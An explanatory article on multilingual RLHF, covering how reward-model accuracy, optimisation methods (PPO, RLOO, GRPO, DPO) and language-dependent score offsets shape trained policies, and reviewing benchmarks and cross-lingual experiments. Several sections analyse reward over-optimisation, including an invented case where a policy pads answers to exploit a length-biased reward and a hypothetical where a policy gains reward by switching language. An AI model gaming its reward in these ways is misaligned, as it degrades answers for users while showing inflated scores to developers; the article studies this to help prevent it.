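# Do better reward models produce better multilingual instruction-following? Reward accuracy, policy optimisation and over-optimisation

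## How a reward model trains a policy in several languages

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use it in place of human judges when they train a language model to follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of answers, fit the reward model to those comparisons, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. According to *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024), the vast majority of work on RLHF has been in a few languages such as English and Chinese, so it is unclear how much carries over to other languages.

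Suppose a team is building an assistant for Korean users. Its reward model ranks 70 of every 100 pairs of Korean answers as Korean speakers would. The team replaces it with one that ranks 80 correctly, then reruns the training with nothing else changed. The 80% accuracy was measured on the reward model, using a set of test pairs, but users interact only with the language model. Whether the assistant gives them better answers, as one would expect, therefore depends on how training uses the reward model's scores to change the language model.

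### From preference pairs to a reward

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. It starts from GPT-3, a model pretrained on internet text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good responses to prompts and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse response. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which was a copy of a fine-tuned model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model to increase that number, using 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The model trained in this last stage is called the policy. Given a prompt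 x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y.

To turn pairs into scores, the recipe borrows an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that people prefer response y_w to response y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training then minimises, over all the pairs,

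−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. In the second case, the update raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any quantity that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. So if an answer to a Korean prompt scores 4 and an answer to an English prompt scores 2, the team cannot tell from those scores which answer is better.

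Training a policy in several languages involves the same stages as training it in one, but good preference data are harder to obtain. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) point out that a team can often assemble fine-tuning data in a new language from existing datasets, while preference data in principle need new human judgments. They instead trained a reward model on preferences in one language, the source, and used it to train a policy that answers in another, the target. Most other projects machine-translate existing preference data. According to *CAPO* (2025), a paper on multilingual preference training, translated preference data often carry over linguistic artefacts and biases from the source language, so they may not reflect what speakers of the target language prefer.

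### What β does

Policy optimisation looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and π₀ is the policy at the start, normally the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over responses that π produces, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), and its unit is the nat.

The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the fine-tuned model it starts from, π₀. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). If two responses are equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A mistaken difference in scores is amplified by the same factor, so how safe a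 low β is depends on how accurate the reward model is. The result also depends on π₀. If the fine-tuned model almost never writes a good Korean answer, even an excellent reward model has little to amplify.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) add in *Back to Basics* that text loses coherence without the penalty.

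### Ways of applying the reward

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, does not train the policy. The developer draws n responses from it, scores them all, and returns the top one. The usual formula for how far this moves the output from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n nats, which is strictly an upper bound. This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the number of responses needed rises quickly with distance. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or 8.4 nats, using roughly 700 GPU-hours for a thousand prompts. Wu and colleagues used best-of-n for part of their analysis because it let them examine a reward model without the complications of a training run.

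Online methods change the policy's weights over repeated rounds. In each round, the current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used in the InstructGPT recipe, treats each token as a separate action. It trains an additional network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come, and it clips updates that would change a token's probability too much at once. PPO can require holding four models in memory. Ahmadian and colleagues doubted that language models need this complexity. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and a simpler method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), beat PPO on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset.

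RLOO draws k responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, compares each reward with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

If four Korean responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best one gets an advantage of +4 under RLOO and about +1.6 under GRPO, while the worst gets −2.7 and −1.1. If the gaps between the scores were ten times smaller, the RLOO advantages would also be ten times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same. Under GRPO, a group of near-ties therefore changes the policy about as much as a group with clear winners. How widely a reward model spreads its scores also affects training speed considerably. *OR Else* (2026) cautions that the group's size and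 the diversity of its rewards limit how informative the group estimate can be.

These comparisons are usually between answers to the same prompt in the same language, but the answers can also be in different languages. Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, had the policy answer each training question in several languages and updated it on the relative quality of the answers. They report consistent multilingual gains. This method needs a reward source that is more consistent across languages, because any tendency to score text in one language higher than equally good text in another would directly bias the comparison.

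Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the cycle altogether. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and substituted that into the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π₀(y_l|x)] ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. In the original version, people label the pairs and there is no separate reward model. Most languages lack human labels, but a reward model can label the pairs instead. Each label records only which response scored higher, so a more accurate reward model changes training only on the pairs it labels differently.

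Dang and colleagues built pairs of responses in 23 languages from roughly 50,000 English prompts, which they machine-translated. For the non-English languages, one response in each pair was machine-translated from English, and a stronger multilingual model wrote the other directly in the language. The reward model marked the translated response as worse 91% of the time, so a rule that always rejected the translation would have produced nearly the same dataset.

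In the same project, the optimisation method affected the results even when the reward model stayed fixed. The researchers used one reward model both to label pairs for DPO and to score fresh responses for RLOO, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23. With training data in five languages, the RLOO policy beat the starting model on 54.4% of prompts and lost on 35.8%, averaged over all 23 languages. The DPO policy won on 43.8% and lost on 39.1%. A team that changes its reward model and optimiser at the same time therefore can't tell which change caused an improvement.

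Much of the multilingual evidence involves DPO. *MAPO* (2024), for instance, trained multilingual reasoning with both PPO and DPO, and its reward was a translation model's estimate of how well the non-English reasoning matched the English. DPO puts less sustained pressure on the reward than a long online run does, because the policy never gets a score for anything new it writes and so cannot keep finding responses that the reward model overrates. A good DPO result in Korean is therefore weak evidence that the same reward model would remain reliable over thousands of steps of PPO or GRPO. DPO can still over-optimise, though; *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same pattern of improvement followed by decline in direct methods without a reward model.

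### What the numbers measure

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. When people provide the labels, the highest attainable accuracy is well below 100% because annotators often disagree. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Coste and colleagues put the usual range of agreement at 60–75%.

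A trained policy's win rate is how often a judge, human or machine, prefers its response to that of a comparison model, often the policy before training. Wu and colleagues treat 50% as no improvement. Dang and colleagues allow ties, so a policy can win 47.0% of the time, lose 37.1%, and still have improved. This difference alone makes win rates from different papers hard to compare.

Training raises a score called the proxy reward, which only approximates what people want. Measuring how good the approximation is requires a ground truth, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every step of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the score from a large reward model, called the gold reward, as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models on pairs of responses labelled by the large model, then tracked both scores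 as they optimised against a proxy. Over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

An invented example shows how this can happen to a fairly accurate reward model. A user asks how often to water a cactus, and the policy might give a curt reply, a complete one, or the complete one padded to three times its length. The gold rewards for these replies are 2, 8 and 5. The proxy overrates long answers and gives 2, 6 and 9, so it orders two of the three pairs correctly. Training first moves the policy from the curt reply to the complete one, and both rewards rise. It then moves the policy to the padded reply, which raises the proxy reward from 6 to 9 but lowers the gold reward from 8 to 5. A different proxy that gives 3, 9 and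 1 is equally accurate, since its only error is to rank the curt reply above the padded one, but training against it stops at the complete reply.

### Between accuracy and behaviour

A reward model's accuracy depends on the pairs it is tested on. If the benchmark for the cactus question had contained only curt and complete answers, the proxy that rewards length would have scored 100%. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress that during training the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so a benchmark built from other prompts and other models' responses may be misleading. The mismatch can also grow as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* describes retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, because an old reward model may no longer be able to supervise the current policy. For the Korean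 team, the improvement from 70 to 80 therefore matters most if the test pairs resemble what its own model writes, both early and late in training.

Reward quality also varies by language, which an average can hide. The InstructGPT dataset was over 96% English. Dang and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 91.0% of pairs in Portuguese and 84.4% in Turkish, with an average of 87.3% over 23 languages. This fairly narrow range is encouraging, but the figures measure agreement between two models, which would rise if both misjudged Turkish in the same way.

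A model usually does the final evaluation too. Wu and colleagues compared their judges with human raters in English and Spanish. On summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish, while human raters agreed with each other 63% and 67% of the time, respectively. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, and the samples of 100 to 250 responses are too small to settle the differences of a few points. English and Spanish are both widely spoken, though, so these results are little evidence of how well the judge would do in Korean.

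Judges also have biases, including one towards longer text. In summarisation tests by Dang and colleagues, the starting model's summaries averaged 138 tokens, the best RLOO policy's 171 and the best DPO policy's 234. The researchers thought length unlikely to explain RLOO's large gains, but acknowledged that GPT-4's known bias towards longer text could have favoured DPO. If a new reward model and the judge both overrate long Korean answers, the policy's win rate will rise whether or not users benefit.

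## What benchmarks show about reward models outside English

The agreement figures from Dang and colleagues describe one reward model on one project's data. Comparing reward models requires a shared set of test pairs, and M-RewardBench is a widely used set for languages other than English. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built it from RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each instance is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. M-RewardBench scores are pairwise accuracies, so guessing would give 50%.

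M-RewardBench has 2,869 instances in each of 23 languages (Chinese counts twice, once for each script). Half of the instances in each language, 1,430, test reasoning (mathematics and code). Another 736 test safety, 407 belong to Chat-Hard, a set of pairs meant to be hard to judge, and 296 are ordinary chat. German and Chinese also have a translation task, where the reward model picks the better of two translations that people have rated. A large part of the overall score therefore comes from maths, code and refusals rather than from the open-ended requests that an assistant for Korean users would mostly get.

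### The gap with English

Gureja and colleagues ran more than twenty models on both benchmarks, and all of them did worse outside English. Generative reward models, which are ordinary language models prompted to pick the better answer, lost about 3 points on average and 6 at worst. Classifier reward models, which output a single number as in the InstructGPT recipe, lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 at worst. Models trained with DPO, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward, did about as badly as the classifiers.

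Among the ten best models, the average drop was about 6 points in each of Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety, and about 2 in Reasoning. But in Chat, two classifiers, URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B and BTRM-Qwen2-7B, lost 20.8 and 10.3 points, while GPT-4 Turbo lost 1.6. This complicates training, because PPO, RLOO and GRPO need a score for every response the policy writes, and a small classifier can produce one with little compute.

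English results predict the multilingual ranking of models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.92, but they're a poor guide to accuracy in any particular language. Averaged over all the models, accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and it tended to be higher in languages with more training data. Individual models can vary much more. Tülu 2.5 13B RM, a classifier, scored 75.2% in Portuguese, 62.6% in Korean and 56.3% in Hindi, so its average of 66.9% overstates its accuracy in Korean by about 4 points and in Hindi by more than 10. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language.

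The researchers also checked whether a model picks the same response when the same instance appears in English and in another language. No model did so consistently, and the more accurate models weren't always more consistent. Gemma 2 9B had a higher average accuracy than Llama 3 70B but changed its choice more often. Most changes occurred in Chat.

### Machine translation with human checks

Some of this gap could come from bad translations. Gureja and colleagues made M-RewardBench by running RewardBench through the Google Translate API, having people evaluate the output, and removing prompts with several translation errors. They list not having tried human-written translations as a limitation. Later papers disagree about how the benchmark was translated. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *MR3*, correctly describe Google Translate followed by human filtering, but Zhou, Resck and colleagues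 (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, describe every language as professionally human-translated.

Scores were 1 to 3 points higher when the benchmark was translated with Google Translate than with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model. Human translation might raise the non-English scores a little further, but probably not by the 20 points that URM lost in chat.

Translation could also change which response is better. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the benchmark's labels on 80–87% of a sample before the cleaning and on 94–98% after it. The later figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers had discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated labels in between.

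The cleaning also removed prompts that only make sense in English, such as requests for rhymes or grammar corrections, and the researchers did not add equivalents in the other languages. M-RewardBench therefore hardly tests language-specific features, such as whether a Korean answer uses the right level of politeness. Gureja and colleagues say it does not explicitly test cultural preferences either.

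### Near-ties that other benchmarks break

The scores from 2024 are well out of date. Anugraha and colleagues used 100,000 examples in 72 languages to train mR3, a family of generative reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They compared mR3 with many other models on M-RewardBench and on two benchmarks that depend less on translated English.

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) has 4,981 instances in 18 languages. The chat pairs come from conversations that people wrote and ranked, and the maths solutions come from a model that answered in the language of the question. Two subsets cover problems that barely arise in an English benchmark. Linguistics tests whether the reward model can recognise rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order in six languages. In Language Hallucination, the rejected response is a good answer into which GPT-4o has inserted words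 from other languages. A second benchmark, IndoPref, has 522 Indonesian prompts and 4,099 pairs of responses from five language models, with human labels.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models that Anugraha and colleagues tested.

| Model | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 90.8 | 89.2 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.6 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 68.4 |
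| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.3 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.7 | 88.5 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| M-Prometheus-14B | 79.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 | 48.2 |

mR3 and Nemotron are nearly tied on M-RewardBench, at 89.2 and 89.0, but they are ten points apart on MM-Eval and nearly six apart on IndoPref. M-Prometheus trails Nemotron by almost ten points on M-RewardBench, beats it by one on MM-Eval, and scores slightly below chance on IndoPref. A team that looked only at M-RewardBench would have no reason to prefer mR3 to Nemotron, though the choice would probably matter if its users write in Indonesian.

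The gap with English has nearly closed on these test pairs. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-14B are general-purpose models without special training as judges, and each scores only about 1.3 points lower than in English. Classifiers have improved too. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on cross-lingual preference training, reports that the recent classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B outperforms the baselines in the original M-RewardBench study. So many models now score just below 90% that the benchmark probably can't separate good reward models any more.

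The lower scores on IndoPref may reflect disagreement among annotators rather than models being bad at Indonesian. If Indonesian annotators agree with each other about 60–75% of the time, which Coste and colleagues consider usual, then 74% is close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

MM-Eval has its own difficulty because its pairs differ between languages. In its Reasoning subset, evaluators did better in low-resource languages (those with little training text) than in high-resource ones. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that generated the solutions made cruder, more easily spotted mistakes in low-resource languages. M-RewardBench avoids this problem by keeping the content the same across languages, but this means it tests reward models on translated text that no policy generated.

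Neither design guarantees that a higher score means a better policy, and Gureja and colleagues say the link is unclear for M-RewardBench. Son and colleagues ran a small test of the link using best-of-n sampling. They sampled 32 answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to each problem in a multilingual set of olympiad mathematics, and had five reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters pick the best. Rankings on MM-Eval tracked the results closely (R² = 0.85, p = 0.03), while rankings on RewardBench and M-RewardBench had almost no relation to them. This favours MM-Eval, but the test used only five reward models, covered only mathematics, and did not train a policy. Anugraha and colleagues did train policies, with both mR3 and Nemotron, and the next section covers their results.

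### Scores that depend on the language

All of these accuracies depend only on which of two responses scores higher. Zhou, Resck and colleagues looked at the scores themselves. They took prompts and rejected responses from RewardBench and M-RewardBench, which gave them the same content in English and 22 other languages. Four reward models and four language models then scored each response on its own, with the language models using a scale from 1 to 5. If language made no difference, the average score would be the same in all 23 languages.

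The prompted models' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. On a normalised scale, the reward models scored English lowest (−0.54) and Greek highest (+0.54), with Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi near the top and Korean at +0.07. Languages with less text on the web generally scored higher. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web, was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern.

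One example is the loaded question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenges the premise, and the rejected one accepts it. Skywork-Reward-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, a difference of about eight points for the same content. It scored the better answer higher than the rejected one in both languages, so both comparisons count as correct under pairwise accuracy.

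Applying one cut-off score to every language lets through a much larger share of responses in some languages than in others. The researchers set the cut-off at the median score for each model and category, then counted how many responses passed in each language. On safety data scored by the Skywork model, 23% of English responses passed and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although the model's pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. Across the four reward models and four categories, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates averaged 33 percentage points. It was widest in Chat-Hard, at 43 points. A team that builds training data by keeping every response above a single score would therefore keep too many weak responses in Greek and discard too many good ones in English.

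Zhou, Resck and colleagues present this as a bias that persists even when pairwise accuracy is above 90%. In their own results, however, the four reward models averaged between 83% and 91% across chat and safety, and URM scored only 56% on Hebrew chat. Their argument doesn't depend on the higher figure. Adding the same amount to every score in a language can't change any ranking within that language, so pairwise accuracy would miss the shift.

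### Is it really a constant?

The simplest explanation for the acceptance gap is that each reward model adds a fixed bonus for each language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested this by subtracting each language's average from its scores. The gap fell from 33.4 points to 11.6, so a fixed bonus explains most of it. Part of the remainder comes from the spread of scores, which was widest in English. Of the variation left after the subtraction, 18.8% was specific to particular combinations of language and item, meaning that some responses scored higher or lower in one language than a fixed bonus would predict. Some of those cases may be translation errors, since the text came from Google Translate.

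Son and colleagues give a stronger reason for doubt. They asked evaluators to score good and bad reading-comprehension tests in 122 languages. Each good test was a coherent, human-translated passage with its own question and answers, while each bad test shuffled together pieces from different tests. The lower-resource the language, the more the evaluators overrated the bad tests and underrated the good ones. In its written explanations, one evaluator, Prometheus2-8x7B, praised the clear question in a shuffled Amharic test and found fault with a coherent test in Malayalam.

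Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored only the rejected responses. If the pattern in the 122 languages holds for their reward models too, these are the responses on which low-resource text gains, and good responses in Hindi or Greek might get a smaller bonus or even a penalty. This matters for training because a policy writes fewer bad responses as it improves.

The direction of the bias is also unsettled. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, gave seven prompted judges two answers to the same multiple-choice question, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, the judges mostly favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus-14B almost always favoured the other language. The paper also cites several earlier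 studies in which judges scored answers one at a time and gave lower scores to those in low-resource languages. These experiments used prompted judges, so they don't directly contradict the −0.81 for trained reward models, but they make it unsafe to assume that every evaluator favours Hindi.

The cause is also unclear. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that a model gives higher scores to text it is less certain about. Average scores were higher in languages where the underlying language model assigned a lower probability to the whole response. Within a single language, however, less probable responses scored higher or lower depending on the model and the task. The probability of a whole response also falls as the number of tokens grows, and tokenisers split text in low-resource languages into more tokens. A reward model biased towards long answers might therefore produce some of the same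 correlation.

### When the offset cancels

Whether any of this affects a policy depends on which responses the training algorithm compares. Suppose for simplicity that the bonus is constant, and write the score of a response as

r = q + b,

where q is its quality and b is the language offset, which is the same for every response in that language. In a GRPO group where all the responses are in Korean, the average score is the average quality plus b. Subtracting it from each score leaves q minus the average quality, and b has gone. The standard deviation doesn't contain b either, so the advantages are exactly what they would be without any offset. The same happens under RLOO. In a DPO pair, the reward model compares q₁ + b with q₂ + b, and the label depends only on quality. This is a case of the result of Rafailov and colleagues, because the offset depends only on the prompt when every response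 to it is in one language.

The drift towards the middle is also partly harmless. If a reward model halves all quality differences in Swahili, GRPO advantages and DPO labels stay the same, and only a policy trained with RLOO would learn more slowly in Swahili than in English. This assumes that the responses stay in the same order, which random errors can change more easily when the differences are smaller.

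The offsets no longer cancel if one response in the group is in a different language. In a hypothetical group of four responses to an English prompt, English has an offset of 0 and the other language has an offset of 0.5.

| Response | Quality | Offset | Score | Advantage if scored on quality | Actual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, best | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | +1.34 | +0.17 |
| English, middle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.45 | −0.51 |
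| English, worst | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −1.18 |
| Other language | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1.34 | +1.52 |

The worst response receives the highest reward, so GRPO makes it more likely. The best English response gets almost no credit, and the middle one, which should have become slightly more likely, becomes less likely. In this group, the switched response has a positive advantage whenever the offset exceeds 0.2, the difference between its quality and the English average.

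How far this goes depends on how often the starting policy switches language. Suppose it writes the best English response 1,000 times as often as the response in the other language. Their scores differ by 0.2, so with β at 0.1, the exact solution from the first section makes the switched response e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the English one. The policy would still write the English response about 135 times as often. At the same β, an offset of eight points, like the one between Skywork's two scores for the free-speech answer, would outweigh any realistic starting ratio.

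Some training methods, like the one by Guo and colleagues, mix languages on purpose. *CroCo* does so by applying DPO to pairs of responses in different languages. An offset in reward scores between the two languages could flip a pair's label if the winner were chosen by raw score.

The incentive to switch language in ordinary training is still an inference. Zhou, Resck and colleagues didn't train a policy, and say only that their findings could imply such an incentive. Their main experiment translated the prompt along with the response, so it doesn't cover the example above, in which an English prompt gets a foreign answer. Some of the measured offset may come from the prompt's language, and that part would be the same whatever language the policy answered in. A reward model might also give a lower score to an answer in the wrong language. The Skywork model that scored the Ukrainian answer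 eight points higher was also tested in MM-Eval, where Son and colleagues found that it chose the clean response over the one with foreign words 84% of the time. That subset tests stray words, not whole answers in another language, but it suggests that a policy answering an English prompt in Ukrainian might get less than the full eight points.

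## Experiments that change only the reward model

To learn how a reward model's benchmark score affects the policy trained with it, a researcher has to optimise the same policy twice with the same prompts and settings, changing only the reward model. Wu and colleagues ran the first systematic experiment of this kind across languages. They trained a separate reward model on each of several languages, then used each one to optimise a policy in every language.

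### Thirty-six combinations of languages

The larger part of the experiment was summarisation in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Each reward model was trained on between 7,700 and 14,000 human ratings of individual summaries in one language as good or bad. Pairing the six reward models with the six target languages gives 36 combinations, and in 30 of them the reward model's language differs from the target language. For every combination, Wu and colleagues optimised mT5-XL, a 3.7-billion-parameter model, with PPO and separately with best-of-64.

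The other half was open-ended dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The human comparisons came from the OpenAssistant dataset, and the policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2. PPO barely worked with any reward model, with win rates between 47.5% and 54.5%, so the useful dialogue results come from best-of-64.

Optimising against a reward model trained on another language usually worked. With best-of-64 sampling and PaLM-2-L as the judge, the optimised summaries beat the starting model's in 32 of the 36 language combinations. In 17 of the 30 mismatched combinations, the source-language reward model gave a higher win rate than the one trained on the target language. On Russian summaries, for instance, the English reward model reached 70.7% and the Russian one 63.6%. With this judge, the English reward model gave the highest win rate in all six languages.

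Human raters, who judged only English and Spanish, also preferred the optimised responses. They chose English dialogue responses picked by the Spanish reward model 71.4% of the time, and those picked by the English one 67.6% of the time. With 100 responses per combination, each figure is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the ratings are good evidence that transfer between languages works but very weak evidence about which reward model is better.

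Training the reward model on the target language made almost no difference on average. Each reward model appears once with its own language and five times with others, and so does each target language, so plain averages give a fair comparison. With best-of-64 and PaLM-2-L as judge, the matched combinations average 58.7% and the mismatched ones 58.8%. With GPT-4 as judge the figures are 58.6% and 58.4%, and for PPO they are 59.0% and 58.4%. Counting wins makes foreign reward models look better, mostly because the English one does well across target languages.

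### Did accuracy predict the win rate?

The choice of reward model mattered more. The table gives averages over all six target languages, calculated from the results Wu and colleagues published for each combination, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column shows how far PPO moved the policy from its starting point.

| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-64 win rate (%) | PPO win rate (%) | KL after PPO (nats) |
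|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 68.5 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 2.0 |
| Spanish | 68.1 | 59.1 | 58.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 67.8 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 0.8 |
| Vietnamese | 67.3 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 2.0 |
| English | 66.9 | 61.9 | 59.0 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 64.8 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 0.6 |

The Turkish reward model was the most accurate and did well with both methods, and the Russian one was the least accurate and did badly with both. For the models in between, accuracy predicted performance poorly. For each target language, Wu and colleagues ranked the six reward models by accuracy on that language and by the win rate of the resulting policy. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite, averaged 0.1. The more accurate of two reward models therefore gave the better policy only about 55% of the time.

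In German, the reward models' accuracy ranking differed sharply from their win-rate ranking. The English reward model was the least accurate of the six on German summaries, at 62.2%, while the German one scored 71.0%. Yet when PaLM-2-L was the judge, the English reward model's selections had the highest win rate, 56.4%, compared with 52.3% for the German reward model's. GPT-4 ranked the Turkish reward model first, but also ranked the English one above the German one.

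These results are weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter, for two reasons. The first is that the reward models hardly differed in accuracy. Their averages lie within four points of each other, and each language had only 1,100 to 2,100 test summaries, so the accuracy figure for any one language is uncertain by two to three points. Noise of that size would scramble the ranking even if accuracy mattered a great deal.

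The other reason is that raters labelled summaries one at a time, so this accuracy measures how often the reward model's score falls on the correct side of a cut-off, not how often it ranks a pair correctly. If the English reward model scored every German summary too high by the same amount, it would mislabel many bad summaries as good, but best-of-64 would still pick the same winner from each set of 64. Wu and colleagues did not check for this, so it is only a possible explanation for the German result.

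The dialogue experiment is a useful comparison because its accuracies were pairwise and differed more. The Russian reward model had only 2,627 training comparisons, against 22,076 for the English one and 13,714 for the Spanish one. It ranked 56.6% of English pairs correctly, compared with 68.4% for the English reward model. Both judges ranked the English reward model first, the Spanish one second and the Russian one last in all three target languages. Ranking by accuracy gives the same order in English and Spanish. In Russian, the only difference is that the Spanish reward model scored 0.7 points above the English one. Even for Russian dialogue, with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English reward model gave a win rate of 59.6%, against 52.5% for the Russian one.

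A gap of around ten points in reward model accuracy came with a clear difference between the policies, while gaps of two or three points did not. The Korean team's improvement from 70% to 80% would be comparable to the larger gap. However, three reward models are too few to establish a rule, and the amount of training data varied along with accuracy.

The optimisation method can also change which reward model looks best. The Vietnamese reward model came last with best-of-64 and first with PPO. Best-of-64 uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO also responds to the size of the gaps between them. Wu and colleagues kept β at 0.1 throughout, so a reward model with wider gaps would move the policy further in the same number of steps. This fits the last two columns of the table, where ranking the reward models by how far they moved the policy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by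 PPO win rate, with only English and Spanish swapped. The Vietnamese reward model may therefore have won under PPO because it moved the policy further, not because its scores were more accurate.

### Can a policy exploit its own language?

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for why a reward model trained in another language sometimes did better than one trained in the target language. A German reward model might overrate certain German words, and a policy that writes German could then earn undeserved reward by using them. An English reward model might overrate certain English words in the same way, but a German policy almost never writes them, so the flaw does little harm.

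The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from an attempt to predict each reward model's scores from word counts alone. A good prediction would suggest that the reward model relies on vocabulary. Word counts explained 65% of the variation in scores when the reward model and the text were in the same language, and 63% when they weren't. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only two percentage points, and both figures are high. The analysis also covers scores on existing text, not what a policy learned to write.

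They also point out that foreign reward models beat same-language ones much less often when the target-language reward model was itself the judge. This would happen if that reward model scored certain words too highly. But it would happen under best-of-64 anyway, because the response selected with that reward model already has the highest of its 64 scores, so a response selected with another reward model can't score higher.

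Wu and colleagues also translated the source-language ratings into the target language and trained new reward models on the translations. These got an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for the original source-language reward models. Both sets learned from the same judgments, so the source-language models seem to have been safer, even though they were trained in a foreign language. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors could account for the gap.

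If exploitation within a language did much harm, the matched combinations should have done worse on average, and they did not. The harm might still exist but be offset by the benefits of native ratings. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the English reward model was good in general. It had at least 60% more training data than any of the others, and Wu and colleagues suggest that English annotation may be of higher quality.

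### The missing curve

Wu and colleagues also report observing no over-optimisation. They plotted the win rate of each finished policy against its KL divergence, saw no clear relation across the language combinations, and found this reassuring.

That plot can't settle the question because it shows only where each policy ended. A policy might have peaked at step 600 and then got worse until step 1,000. Differences between languages also make the plot harder to interpret. After PPO, the Russian policies had moved at most 0.15 nats from where they started, while the Vietnamese ones had moved up to 4.37.

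They trained policies with same-language reward models and, during training, also scored the output with reward models from other languages. This is the closest they come to an over-optimisation curve. The scores from the other-language models rose throughout training, which is mildly encouraging because those models were not used to train the policy and so provide a partly independent check. However, all of the reward models came from the same base model and the same rating project, so they may share the same errors.

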